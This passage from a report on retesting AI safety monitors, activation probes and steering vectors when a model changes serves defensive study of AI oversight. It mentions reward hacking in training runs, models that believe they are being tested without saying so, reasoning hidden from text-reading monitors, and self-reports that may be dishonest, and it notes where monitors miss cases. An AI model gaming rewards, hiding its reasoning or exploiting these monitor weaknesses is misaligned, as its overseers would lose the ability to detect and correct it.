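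An imperfect translation would do less harm here than in a search for rare attacks. Suppose half of 1,000 training runs involve reward hacking. At a 1% false alarm rate, the translated probe in the calculation above would flag about 170 of the 500 bad runs and 5 of the good ones. Those flags would be enough to show a developer that a training task rewards cheating and needs fixing. But the probe would miss about 330 bad runs, so it couldn't be relied on to stop each one as it happens, which is another use Goodfire proposes.

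Anthropic is more cautious about its own monitors. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That judgment concerns monitors in the models they were built for, and moving one to another model adds a further source of error.

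A monitor can depend closely on the model it was built for. One example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, the kind of tool Vitenko used to build a steering vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) started both halves of the autoencoder as copies of the model whose activations it would describe. They trained separate autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder helped auditors find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. With this method, a new model gets its own autoencoder, which requires another training run and another round of validation.

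Some controls avoid the problem by not using a direction. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that appends a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. In Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false alarm rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures aren't comparable with the detection rates calculated above because they are shares of what another classifier flagged, not of all misuse.

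An instruction in plain language works in any model that can follow it, and Zhang and colleagues report that models' assessments improve as the models do. But the method relies on the model to report honestly, so it is better suited to detecting misuse by a user than misbehavior by the model. An activation probe may still be useful when the model's own account is in doubt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Operators therefore have good reason to combine several kinds of monitor.

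### Retesting after a model change

A change of seed, size or developer should always trigger a full retest, and so should fine-tuning, given how often it broke Duan's probes. Quantization usually needs only a spot check. When a team has more probes than it can recheck, prediction can help it decide where to start. Duan trained a predictor on information available before the update, such as the probe's original accuracy, its layer and the type of update. Rechecking the 30% of cases that the predictor ranked highest caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler rankings did. But for a model it hadn't been trained on, the predictor barely improved on a table of past averages.

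The retest should begin with a native version of the control, computed from new labeled examples in the new model. Without it, the team can't tell whether a translated control fails because the translation is bad or because no vector controls the behavior well in that model. The team should also decide beforehand how many missed cases and false alarms it can accept, and reject both versions if neither meets that standard. Matching the native version isn't enough, because a translated probe could match a native probe that detects only 20% of cases.

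Random control vectors should go through the same steps as the real vector, including the map and any rescaling. With 20 random vectors, the real one has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all of them if it is no better than they are. For probes, maps fitted on shuffled pairs serve the same purpose. The team should also test a probe on the kind of text it will be applied to in deployment. In a small comparison by Duan, AUROC fell by 0.08 after updates for probes applied to the model's responses and by 0.03 for probes applied to the prompts.

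A team also needs to test a steering vector's side effects on more than harmless text, because a vector meant to improve one safety property can weaken another. *STR* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce such effects, steers three models toward corrigibility and then gives them harmful requests. It scores the full written answers on whether they do what was asked, and it reserves three sets of harmful requests for the final test. These are good practices for any retest. *STR* uses the same multiplier in every model, which is enough to compare methods within one model. A team that moves a vector to a new model, however, has to run these tests at many strengths and look for a range in which the vector suppresses the behavior, side effects stay acceptable and a small error in strength does no harm. If no such range exists, the vector isn't usable in that model, whatever its transfer ratio.

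When someone may be looking for a control's weak spots, its worst-case results matter more than its average. The team should report results separately for each language, prompt format, conversation length and type of attack, and should include attackers who know about the control. The lowest-scoring category in a single test will look worse than it is, because its low score is partly due to bad luck. For example, if a control's true success rate is 90% in each of 20 categories, and each category is tested on 50 prompts, the lowest score will typically be around 82%. Retesting the worst few categories on new prompts separates real weaknesses from bad luck.

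Repeating the retest with several seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, attack success rates under the steering method Flow had an average standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points over three seeds. Two runs of the same method could therefore easily differ by 6 points, as much as the difference between two methods. For mean-difference steering, the average standard deviation was 0.2 points, probably in part because those vectors often changed little.

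Most of these seeds vary only the steps that take little compute, such as which examples go into the vector, how the probe is trained and which texts are used to fit the map. A low spread across them shows that the procedure is stable in one trained model, but not that the control would still work after another training run of that model. No company will train a frontier model ten times to test this. A developer could repeat the whole procedure on several small models trained from different seeds to get a rough idea of the variation between training runs, but models that small may not have the dangerous behavior.
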